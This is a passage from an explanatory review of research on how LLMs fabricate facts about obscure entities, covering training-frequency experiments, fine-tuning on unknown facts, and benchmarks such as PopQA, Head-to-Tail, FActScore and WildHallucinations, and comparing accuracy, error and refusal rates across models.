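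The rule can't hold for every ratio, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors. The forerunner to their paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same in five fine-tuned models. Hron and colleagues' larger models made fewer errors, but the two groups measured different things. A larger model can store more facts, but it may also be more likely to complete a familiar pattern. Zhang and colleagues also compared models from several families, so differences other than size may have contributed to their result.

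They give an example from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. When they asked it who wrote a real paper, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, who co-wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The correct answer was Yi Tay.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) separated relative from absolute frequency. They invented 100 people in 50 pairs and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences connected the person with one of two fictional institutions, and the rest were neutral. The weaker connection always had 2 sentences, while the stronger one had between 2 and 28. Within each pair, the institution with the stronger connection to one person had the weaker connection to the other.

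The test question included short biographies of two people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the institution did not help identify the right person. Tong and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong name to the right one, and how much this preference changed when they replaced one institution with the other. If frequency had no effect, the change should be close to zero.

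| Model | Change in preference, equal exposure (2 and 2 sentences) | Change in preference, unequal exposure (2 and 28 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The figures are averages over three training runs per model, on a logarithmic scale. For Ministral, 0.564 means that changing the institution made the wrong name about 1.8 times as likely per token, relative to the right one. The preference for the wrong name tended to rise with the imbalance in all nine runs. The number of sentences for the weaker connection stayed the same, so its own frequency can't explain the change.

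A shift in a model's preference doesn't always change its answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 false statements about each of 11 targets. At the highest dose, preference shifted toward the false answer in 65 of 66 comparisons. But in a separate run with 999 false statements spread across the targets, neither model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts, although the probability of the false answer's first token rose from under 1% to about 13% in both. The models' choices did change in a different experiment, which kept 465 true statements about each target in the text. They picked the false answer 54.5% of the time after 500 false statements and every time after 1,000.

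The relative frequency of the two entities in a fact also seems to matter. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared facts with their logical inverses, such as "Krebs studied under Bach" and "Bach taught Krebs". OLMo models recognised a fact better when the more common entity was its subject, but showed no significant difference when both entities were common. The study measured frequencies in existing training text rather than changing them, so it is weaker evidence of cause.

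### Training on answers the model did not know

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example questions and answers. Some answers contain facts the model has never learned, and many researchers suspected that training on these teaches it to make up answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

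Gekhman and colleagues first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions. Because every fine-tuning example gave an answer, they could treat lower accuracy as a sign of more fabrication.

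The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. By then it had learned few of the unknown facts, and if training stopped there, leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
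|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Well-known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The well-known facts in the last two columns are those the original model got right with every prompt when it gave its most probable answer. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model got almost half of these well-known facts wrong. Fine-tuning on obscure facts can therefore cause errors about facts the model used to recall reliably.

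Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole fine-tuning set, and accuracy is in percent. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything.

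Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds to questions about things it doesn't know. According to a summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), it imitates the responses given to unknown examples during fine-tuning. If those responses were confident answers, the model would learn to answer confidently. Examples with "I don't know" should therefore encourage it to decline, and the fabrication rate for obscure things would depend partly on a choice developers make after pretraining.

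Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new fictional people, the models' recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. The models' attention patterns, which determine what information they look up, hardly changed, so the new facts had probably corrupted the stored ones. Including some of the original biographies in the fine-tuning set reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse.

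Most of the damage in Zucchet and colleagues' models came early, before they had learned much about the new people, whereas in the PaLM experiment it came late, as the model learned the unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues' models were tiny and had learned only biographies, which may have made them easier to disrupt.

### How far the results carry over

Most of these models were far smaller than current chatbots. The largest in the storage experiments had half a billion parameters, and the largest in the knowledge-graph experiments had 1.6 billion. The effect of size is uncertain, since larger models were better at storing rare facts but worse at resisting common patterns. Exact figures such as 20 or 1,000 exposures are therefore unlikely to apply to a commercial model.

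A model can only memorise synthetic facts, but it can partly guess many real ones, so synthetic biographies may overstate how often a model is wrong about rare things. They also leave out most of the competing material on the web, which would make them understate how often it is wrong.

Several experiments added facts to a model that had already finished pretraining. Tong and colleagues updated only the last four blocks of layers and the final normalisation layer, and made two passes through 4,000 sentences. Repeating a fact many times in quick succession at the end of training may not have the same effect as spreading the same number of repetitions across trillions of tokens.

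*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gave OLMo 2, a model trained on natural text, thousands of documents exactly once and compared each with a similar document that the model had not seen. In 85.4% of pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the document it had seen. The average difference was small, about 2% in the probability of each token, and better prediction of a document's wording does not mean that the model can recall its facts. Kandpal and colleagues tested recall more directly by removing documents from natural text and retraining a model.

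The experiments also provide little evidence about models that can decline to answer. Nearly all of them scored completions or preferences between candidate answers, with no credit for "I don't know". They are good evidence that fewer exposures cause more errors when a model has to answer, but they can't show whether a chatbot's fabrication rate keeps rising as things become more obscure or peaks at moderate obscurity.

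## Short factual questions graded by popularity

Training experiments, mostly on small models that learned invented facts, show that frequency matters. To see how obscurity affects ordinary models, researchers ask them thousands of short questions, each with one right answer, about things of differing popularity. Two groups did this at about the same time in 2022, and both measured only accuracy. Later studies also counted the questions that models declined, and in some of these studies fabrication fell along with accuracy.

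### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues graded each question by the number of training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Smaller models did worse. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

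Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the model could decline to answer, and any reply that didn't match an accepted answer counted as wrong. If BLOOM-176B always answered, it was wrong about 75% of the time on questions with around 10 relevant documents and less than 45% of the time on those with around 10,000. Some answers counted as wrong may have been correct but worded unexpectedly. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with no relevant documents, because a count of zero usually meant that the entity linker had failed. Their curve therefore has no point for facts missing from the training text, where the theory predicts the most fabrication.

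Questions about rare facts were difficult only for models that had to answer from memory. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether these questions were harder in themselves by looking at how well human annotators answered the Natural Questions items with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo, another family of open models, showed roughly the same trend when given the paragraph containing the answer.

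They also tested whether the relevant documents caused the higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. This is good evidence that a large number of relevant documents produces accurate recall, but it can't show whether ten documents are better than one.

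Among Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line to estimate that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, though their introduction says one quadrillion (10¹⁵), a thousand times fewer. The largest model had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, so both figures are far outside the data. They show how slowly accuracy improved with size, but they are not reliable forecasts.

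### A test made of obscure facts

Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test with many more obscure entities. They turned 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film, into about 14,000 questions. They used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a proxy for its popularity.

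The best of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. Popularity predicted accuracy for almost every kind of fact, and more strongly in larger models. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Small models answer so few questions correctly that popularity hardly affects their scores.

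The main exceptions were facts that a model could guess. Accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily with popularity, but on questions about countries it was high regardless of popularity. A model can often guess the country from the name, as with the German town mentioned earlier. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" when asked for a colour. A test with many guessable questions will therefore make models look better informed about obscure things than they are.

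On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion, and 19% for the best GPT-3 model. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly remember more about popular things. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size, and called size highly beneficial. But both groups expected that size alone would not enable any practical model to recall most rare facts.

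With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the best GPT-3 model on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular questions, however, a misleading paragraph could make a large model less accurate. Mallen and colleagues got better results by retrieving a paragraph only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

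PopQA scored refusals and false answers the same, but Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted them separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and told the models to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840.

The entities of each type are ranked by popularity and divided into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The "head" has the most popular entities, the "torso" the next most popular and the "tail" the rest. The groups are very different sizes. For films, the head has 767 titles and the tail has 7.5 million, over 99.9% of all the films.

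The table gives their results for GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta. The last two columns follow from the first two by subtraction and division.

| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, given an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2-70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
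| Llama 2-70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2-70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

Both models became less accurate from the head to the tail, but GPT-4's fabrication rate fell by about a third while Llama 2-70B's rose by about a quarter. GPT-4 attempted 64% of the head questions and only 35% of the tail questions, which more than offset the larger share of its attempts that were wrong. Llama 2-70B declined to answer slightly more than half the questions in every group, so how often it declined barely depended on how obscure the subject was.

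An older open model, LLaMA-33B, got 18% of all the questions right and 80% wrong. It declined only about 2%, despite the same instructions.

Models with similar accuracy can fabricate answers at very different rates. On the academic questions, the hardest in the set, GPT-4 answered 10.0% correctly and 6.8% incorrectly, while Llama 2-70B answered 9.8% correctly and 41.0% incorrectly.

Some of GPT-4's errors came from confusing the subject with a better-known namesake. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title. The answer in the database was Stuart Woods. This resembles the competition between common and rare facts in the training experiments.

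### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li, whose Hackergame test opened the first section, extended the range of popularity in both directions. The full *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into. Li tested 201 models from 27 developers on it.

Six "landmark" models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine each question's tier. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 holds the questions none of the six could answer. The tiers measure difficulty for models, which corresponds only loosely to obscurity. Among the computer scientists in the test, the median citation count falls from 6,859 in tier 3 to 325 in tier 7, but the rank correlation between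 tier and citations is only −0.51.

Across 93 open models with known sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy (R² = 0.91). The gain was 7 points in tier 1, 30 in tier 4 and 2 in tier 7. Even small models answer most tier 1 questions correctly, while the largest open ones answer few in tier 7. Within each tier, accuracy seems to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, flat until they reach a certain size, then steep, then flat again. Some of this pattern comes from the landmark method used to set the tiers, but the pattern also appears in models that weren't landmarks.

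This helps explain the disagreement over size. PopQA's least popular questions were probably as far beyond the models of 2022 as tier 7 was beyond the open models in Li's test. The S-curve is also a reason to distrust the quintillion-parameter estimate, because a straight line fitted to one part of the curve won't fit the rest.

Newer models answer these questions about as accurately as older models of the same size. In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month after accounting for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, was about 2 points a month. If accuracy on such facts stays the same, a model of a given size can fabricate less only by declining to answer more often, unless it can look things up.

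Li's headline score gives no credit for a refusal and no penalty for a wrong answer, so a more cautious model can appear to know less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model got 77% of questions right and 8% wrong, and refused 15%. The newer model got 15% right and 1% wrong, and refused 85%. Li describes the older model as bluffing on these questions, although most of its answers were right. If both models knew the same facts, which no one can check directly, the newer one avoided 7 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost 62 right ones.

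In the questions about computer scientists, models recognised an average of 7% of the researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with 10,000 or more. Having created something widely used mattered more than citations. Models recognised researchers with a very popular software tool or a Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, whatever their citation count, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar counts. After accounting for citations, models recognised 45% of researchers with unusual names and 23% of those with common East Asian surnames, probably because many other people in the training text share those names, which makes each mention harder to connect with the right person.

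### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but can't produce when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

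The researchers tested whether a model had encoded, or stored, a fact by giving it the source article up to the point where the answer appeared. For example, an article about the band Oasis might stop just before the name of the club where they played their first gig. In one version of the test the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question. The model had eight tries at each version. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct.

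The recall test had four questions in two phrasings, with no surrounding text. Two questions asked for the club and two asked for the band. A model passed only if most of its gradable answers to each question were correct.

The best models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without thinking (writing out intermediate text first). Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' difficulty with rare facts is now mostly one of recall.

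Part of that contrast probably comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 96% chance of passing any single test, of either kind, about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one. If the results were independent, it would be counted as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but as recalling only 85% and 63%. Those recall figures almost match Gemini 3 Pro's, even though this hypothetical model does equally well on both kinds of test. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows that the encoding and recall percentages aren't directly comparable.

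Questions asked in reverse provide better evidence. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, for example by asking for the club, and 74% when the question reversed that order and asked for the band. The reverse questions were no harder than the others when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the extra difficulty was in producing the answer rather than recognising the connection.

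Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it cut the best models' overall recall failures to 11% or 12% of facts. The models optimised for thinking gave more consistent answers when they used it, which is evidence against the explanation that thinking varies the answers and so makes one more likely to be right by chance. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They consider it less likely that thinking helps a model work out an answer from related facts, because the questions need only one step.

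They do not report a fabrication rate, because they left unattempted and partly correct answers out of the grades. These made up less than 5% of the total, so nearly all the failures must have been wrong answers. They told the models to give only the answer, which may have discouraged the models from declining. A model can therefore invent a fact about something obscure even though the true fact is in its weights.

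Every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour for training text. Even its least-viewed articles cover things that someone considered notable. So the finding that models have encoded nearly everything doesn't show that they have encoded facts about a local plumber or an uncited paper. In Li's much harder tier 7, thinking no longer helped, as we would expect if the models had never stored those facts.

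### Famous names and obscure facts

Facts about a famous entity can be obscure. Li compared questions whose answer was an entity's name with questions about when it was founded or opened, and used the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the entity as a proxy for its popularity.

| Language editions | Questions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
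| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Names became steadily easier with popularity, but years did not. The last row has few questions, so the apparent drop from 53% to 47% may be due to chance. Still, the gap between names and years was six times as large in the last row as in the first. The gap probably grew because text about popular things seldom gives the year, as with the famous bridge mentioned earlier.

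Models answered 37% to 47% of the questions about years incorrectly, but fewer than 1% of those about capital cities. Capitals are much better known, which accounts for some of the difference. Years are also easy to invent, because almost any year in the right period looks plausible.

A model may decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name, but still answer when it recognises the name and lacks the particular fact. GPT-4's results on Sun and colleagues' general-knowledge questions fit this. It declined 22% of questions about the most popular entities and 51% of those about the least popular. But when Sun and colleagues sorted the same questions by how common the kind of fact was, GPT-4 declined about 37% in both the common and the rare groups, and gave more wrong answers in the rare one (26% against 20%). Llama 2-70B, however, declined more often when the kind of fact was rare.

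Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, ran a larger test of the same idea using company revenues. They asked models more than 197,000 questions, each about a company's revenue in a particular year between 1980 and 2022, covering 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges. A figure within 10% of the true one counted as correct, any other figure as a hallucination, and a reply without a figure as neither.

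They then estimated how the odds of each outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) changed with a company's market value. The table converts their results into the number by which the odds were multiplied when a company was ten times as valuable.

| Model | Odds of a correct figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
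| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

All four models invented more figures for larger companies, but correct figures increased faster. If Llama 3 70B gave a correct figure 20% of the time for some group of companies, a wrong one 30% of the time, and none otherwise, the factors in the table imply that it would be correct about 41% of the time and wrong 34% of the time for companies ten times as valuable. Replies without a figure would fall from 50% to about 25%. Among replies that gave a figure, the share that were wrong would fall from 60% to 46%.

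The same pattern appeared across years. Llama 3 70B gave the correct 1995 revenue for 6% of companies and the correct 2017 revenue for 54%, but the models were also more likely to give a wrong figure for recent years. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about large companies and recent years. They report similar results for three other models, including GPT-4.5, on a smaller sample.

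The method fits a single trend across all company sizes, so it can show that wrong figures increased with size on average, but not whether they peaked at some middle size and then declined. Most businesses are also far more obscure than even the smallest companies in the data, which are listed on a stock exchange and file public accounts.

### How fabrication changes from tier to tier

Li's seven tiers show the curve in more detail, because the full results list wrong answers separately from right ones. The four models behaved very differently.

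| Model | Outcome | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | right | 98% | 98% | 64% | 36% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| | wrong | 1% | 2% | 36% | 64% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | right | 95% | 88% | 31% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| | wrong | 2% | 7% | 23% | 22% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | right | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |
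| | wrong | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 31% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | right | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
| | wrong | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 20% |

Most of the remaining replies are refusals, though some partly correct answers about researchers count as half right.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, almost never declined to answer, so its fabrication rate rose above 90%. Wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta, peaked in the middle tiers, as in the hypothetical table in the first section. They were most common in tiers 3 and 4 and almost disappeared after that, although the model could answer almost none of the later questions correctly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were equally accurate in tier 7, but GPT-5.5 gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

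The fabrication rate is the share of questions a model attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that are wrong, which accounts for all of these shapes. As questions get more obscure, a larger share of attempts is wrong. For Claude Fable 5, that share was about 5% in tier 5, 20% in tier 6 and 50% in tier 7. Once nearly every attempt is wrong, the fabrication rate is almost the same as the share of questions the model attempts. The data support a curve that starts low for famous things and rises as the model's knowledge runs out. After that, the curve stays high if the model keeps answering and falls if it starts declining to answer.

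The rise begins at more obscure tiers for models that know more. It began in tier 3 for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.2 3B, and in tier 6 for the two stronger models. Neither of the stronger models shows a fall by tier 7, and every entity in that tier has an entry in a public database, so the results don't cover more obscure things. The fall at greater obscurity can also explain why GPT-4 made fewer errors about tail entities in *Head-to-Tail*, and why models invented fewer revenues for small companies.

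Differences between neighbouring tiers may partly reflect changes in the mix of questions. Only the questions about researchers include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. These questions make up half of tier 7 but only 30% of tier 6, which may be why Grok 4's wrong answers fell from 26% in tier 6 to 15% in tier 7. The instruction can't explain the peak for Llama 3.2 3B, which gave wrong answers to only 1% of tier 6 even though about 70% of the questions in that tier didn't include it.

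The answer key can also be wrong, especially for obscure things. Li checked the Wikidata questions in tiers 5 to 7 against other sources and found that some sculptures were credited to the foundry that cast them and many company headquarters were out of date. Only about a quarter of the headquarters Li checked for obscure entries were correct. When Li corrected the answers to a handful of questions, all of them moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because models had already been answering them correctly. Li repaired or replaced the faulty questions found in this audit. In tests that take their answers straight from a database, some apparent fabrications about obscure things may be errors in the database.

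## Free-form biographies and descriptions

In a short question, the user asks for one particular fact. A request to describe a person or a company leaves open which facts to include and how many. The model may give only the few facts it has learned, or it may add invented dates, prizes and job titles. One reply can therefore mix true and false statements, and marking the whole reply right or wrong would hide how much of it the model invented.

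### Scoring a biography fact by fact

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used way to score such replies. It splits each reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it didn't.

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary botanist: "Ilona Vadas was a Hungarian botanist, born in 1931, who taught in Szeged. She won a state prize for her work on mosses." A checker would split the text into six facts and compare each with her encyclopedia article.

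| Atomic fact | Encyclopedia article (also imaginary) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vadas was Hungarian | Agrees | Supported |
| Vadas was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
| Vadas was born in 1931 | Gives 1934 | Not supported |
| Vadas taught in Szeged | Agrees | Supported |
| Vadas won a state prize | Mentions no prize | Not supported |
| The prize was for work on mosses | Mentions no prize | Irrelevant |

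The last fact is irrelevant because it depends on an unsupported one, but it stays in the total. Three facts out of six have support, so the biography scores 50%. A model's overall score is the average over all the biographies it attempted:

FActScore = average of (supported facts ÷ all facts in the reply)

Subtracting this score from 100% gives roughly the conditional error rate, counted per fact. Refusals and omissions don't lower the score, so a model can do well by writing only claims that are likely to be correct. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes the score as essentially a measure of precision.

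The score also doesn't show how many unsupported facts a biography contains. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models from 2023, both scored around 40%. But Alpaca's biographies had about 17 facts each and Vicuna's about 46, which implies about 10 unsupported facts per biography for Alpaca and 27 for Vicuna.

### Biographies of rarer people

Min and colleagues had human annotators check the accuracy of model-written biographies of 183 people, all with Wikipedia pages, and compared the scores with how often each person appeared in pretraining text. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most common people to 16% for the rarest. These scores exclude the biographies ChatGPT declined to write, which made up 14% of all requests.

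The reference text may account for some of the fall. Wikipedia articles about obscure people tend to be short, and a true fact that the article leaves out can count as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts labelled unsupported from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, and found that annotators had mislabelled three, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page. Mislabelling at that rate could not explain a drop from 80% to 16%.

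PerplexityAI searches the web, but its score still fell by half between the most common and the rarest people. By contrast, retrieval made accuracy much less dependent on popularity in the short-question studies by Kandpal and Mallen. A biography needs dozens of facts, and a page that supplies one may not contain the others.

Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that models start with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. If so, a longer biography of an obscure person would require more details that the model hasn't learned.

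### Entities without a Wikipedia page

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected about 7,900 names of things people had asked about in a million chatbot conversations. These included driving schools, software packages and podcasts, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each and checked the atomic facts against up to ten web pages from a Google search.

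Under Zhao and colleagues' strict score, a reply passes only if every fact in it has support. The score was lower for entities without a Wikipedia page in all eight models they compared on this point. They conclude that models hallucinate more about such entities, but the score also counts a refusal as a failure, so part of the drop could come from models declining to answer more often.

The largest drops were in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which rarely refused requests. GPT-4o refused 4.5% of all requests, so even if every refusal concerned an entity without a page, refusals could account for at most about 9 percentage points of its drop. Claude 3 Haiku refused 27%, so refusals could have had a much larger effect on its score.

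Refusals also changed which model looked most accurate.

| Model | Requests answered | Supported facts, all answered requests | Supported facts, same 5,891 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% |

The last column covers only entities that all five leading models described. Claude 3 Haiku led on the entities it described but not on this shared set, so its lead came from skipping harder entities.

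Most of a model's paragraphs can contain an unsupported fact even when nearly all its facts are supported. On the shared entities, 95.1% of GPT-4o's facts were supported, but only 39.7% of its paragraphs had no unsupported facts. With about 27 facts per paragraph, unsupported facts scattered at random would have left about 26% of paragraphs without any. They must have clustered in some paragraphs, as they would if the model knew some entities well and others poorly.

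The models without web search also did worse on rarer names. Zhao and colleagues estimated each name's rarity from the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to its text. This is a rough proxy, because an oddly spelled name can be improbable even if it is common in the training text. A manual review also found that 19% to 27% of the facts the fact-checking had marked as unsupported were not errors. Zhao and colleagues dropped every entity for which they found no usable web page, which removed the most obscure ones.

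### Wrong subject or wrong detail

A model can describe the wrong thing altogether, or describe the right thing but get details wrong. *KGHaluBench*, whose refusal figures for Llama and Gemma appear in the first section, measures these errors separately. It asked 25 models for 200-word overviews of random Wikidata entities. Each overview had to include three specified details, such as a person's occupation and place of birth. The instructions told the models to say so if they didn't know the entity well enough.

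About 55% of overviews attempted by models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to match the entity's reference description, compared with about 12% for larger commercial models. Among overviews that did match, the share of requested details that were wrong or missing fell less steeply, from about 52% for the smaller models to 27% for the larger ones. This share overstates fabrication, because it counts an omitted birthplace the same as an invented one. Larger models usually identified the subject but often omitted details or got them wrong.

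GPT-4.1 mini declined 0.4% of the requests and GPT-5 mini declined 49.7%. Calculated as a share of all requests, overviews that didn't match the entity fell from about 22% with GPT-4.1 mini to 4% with GPT-5 mini, and matching ones fell from 78% to 46%. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4 in the seven-tier test.

The benchmark uses popularity only to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions, so it gives no separate error rates for popular and obscure entities. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* had models describe 90 entities from Chinese Wikipedia, 30 each with low, medium and high page views, but it examined which kinds of detail models get wrong and combined the three groups. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates, which fits the poor results for founding years in the previous section.

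### Which names models recognise

Li, who devised the seven-tier test, made a much larger comparison between groups with Shi in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026). They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, giving each name with a short description, such as a person's job, employer and field. They requested about 150 words, or the single word "unknown" if the model didn't recognise the name.

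Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies. A reply counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, true fact that the model couldn't have guessed or copied from the prompt. NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognised the entity, so a score of 0.12 means about four did.

To see how high guessing alone could score, Li and Shi put fictional people, tools and papers through the same process. The people and tools scored at most 0.02. The papers scored 0.06, since a descriptive title reveals the topic.

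| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Researchers who originated a named method | 0.65 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Turing Award winners | 0.97 |

Only about one model in eight could produce any specific details about a typical olympiad gold medallist. The "working researchers" are not entirely ordinary, because Li and Shi chose people with 500 to 30,000 citations.

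The judge's grading rules may also have widened the gap between the medallists and the researchers. For competition participants, the judge could credit only facts in the reference answer or major, well-documented achievements. For other people, it could also credit smaller facts missing from the reference answer if it was confident they were true. A true but little-known fact about an obscure person could therefore earn no credit.

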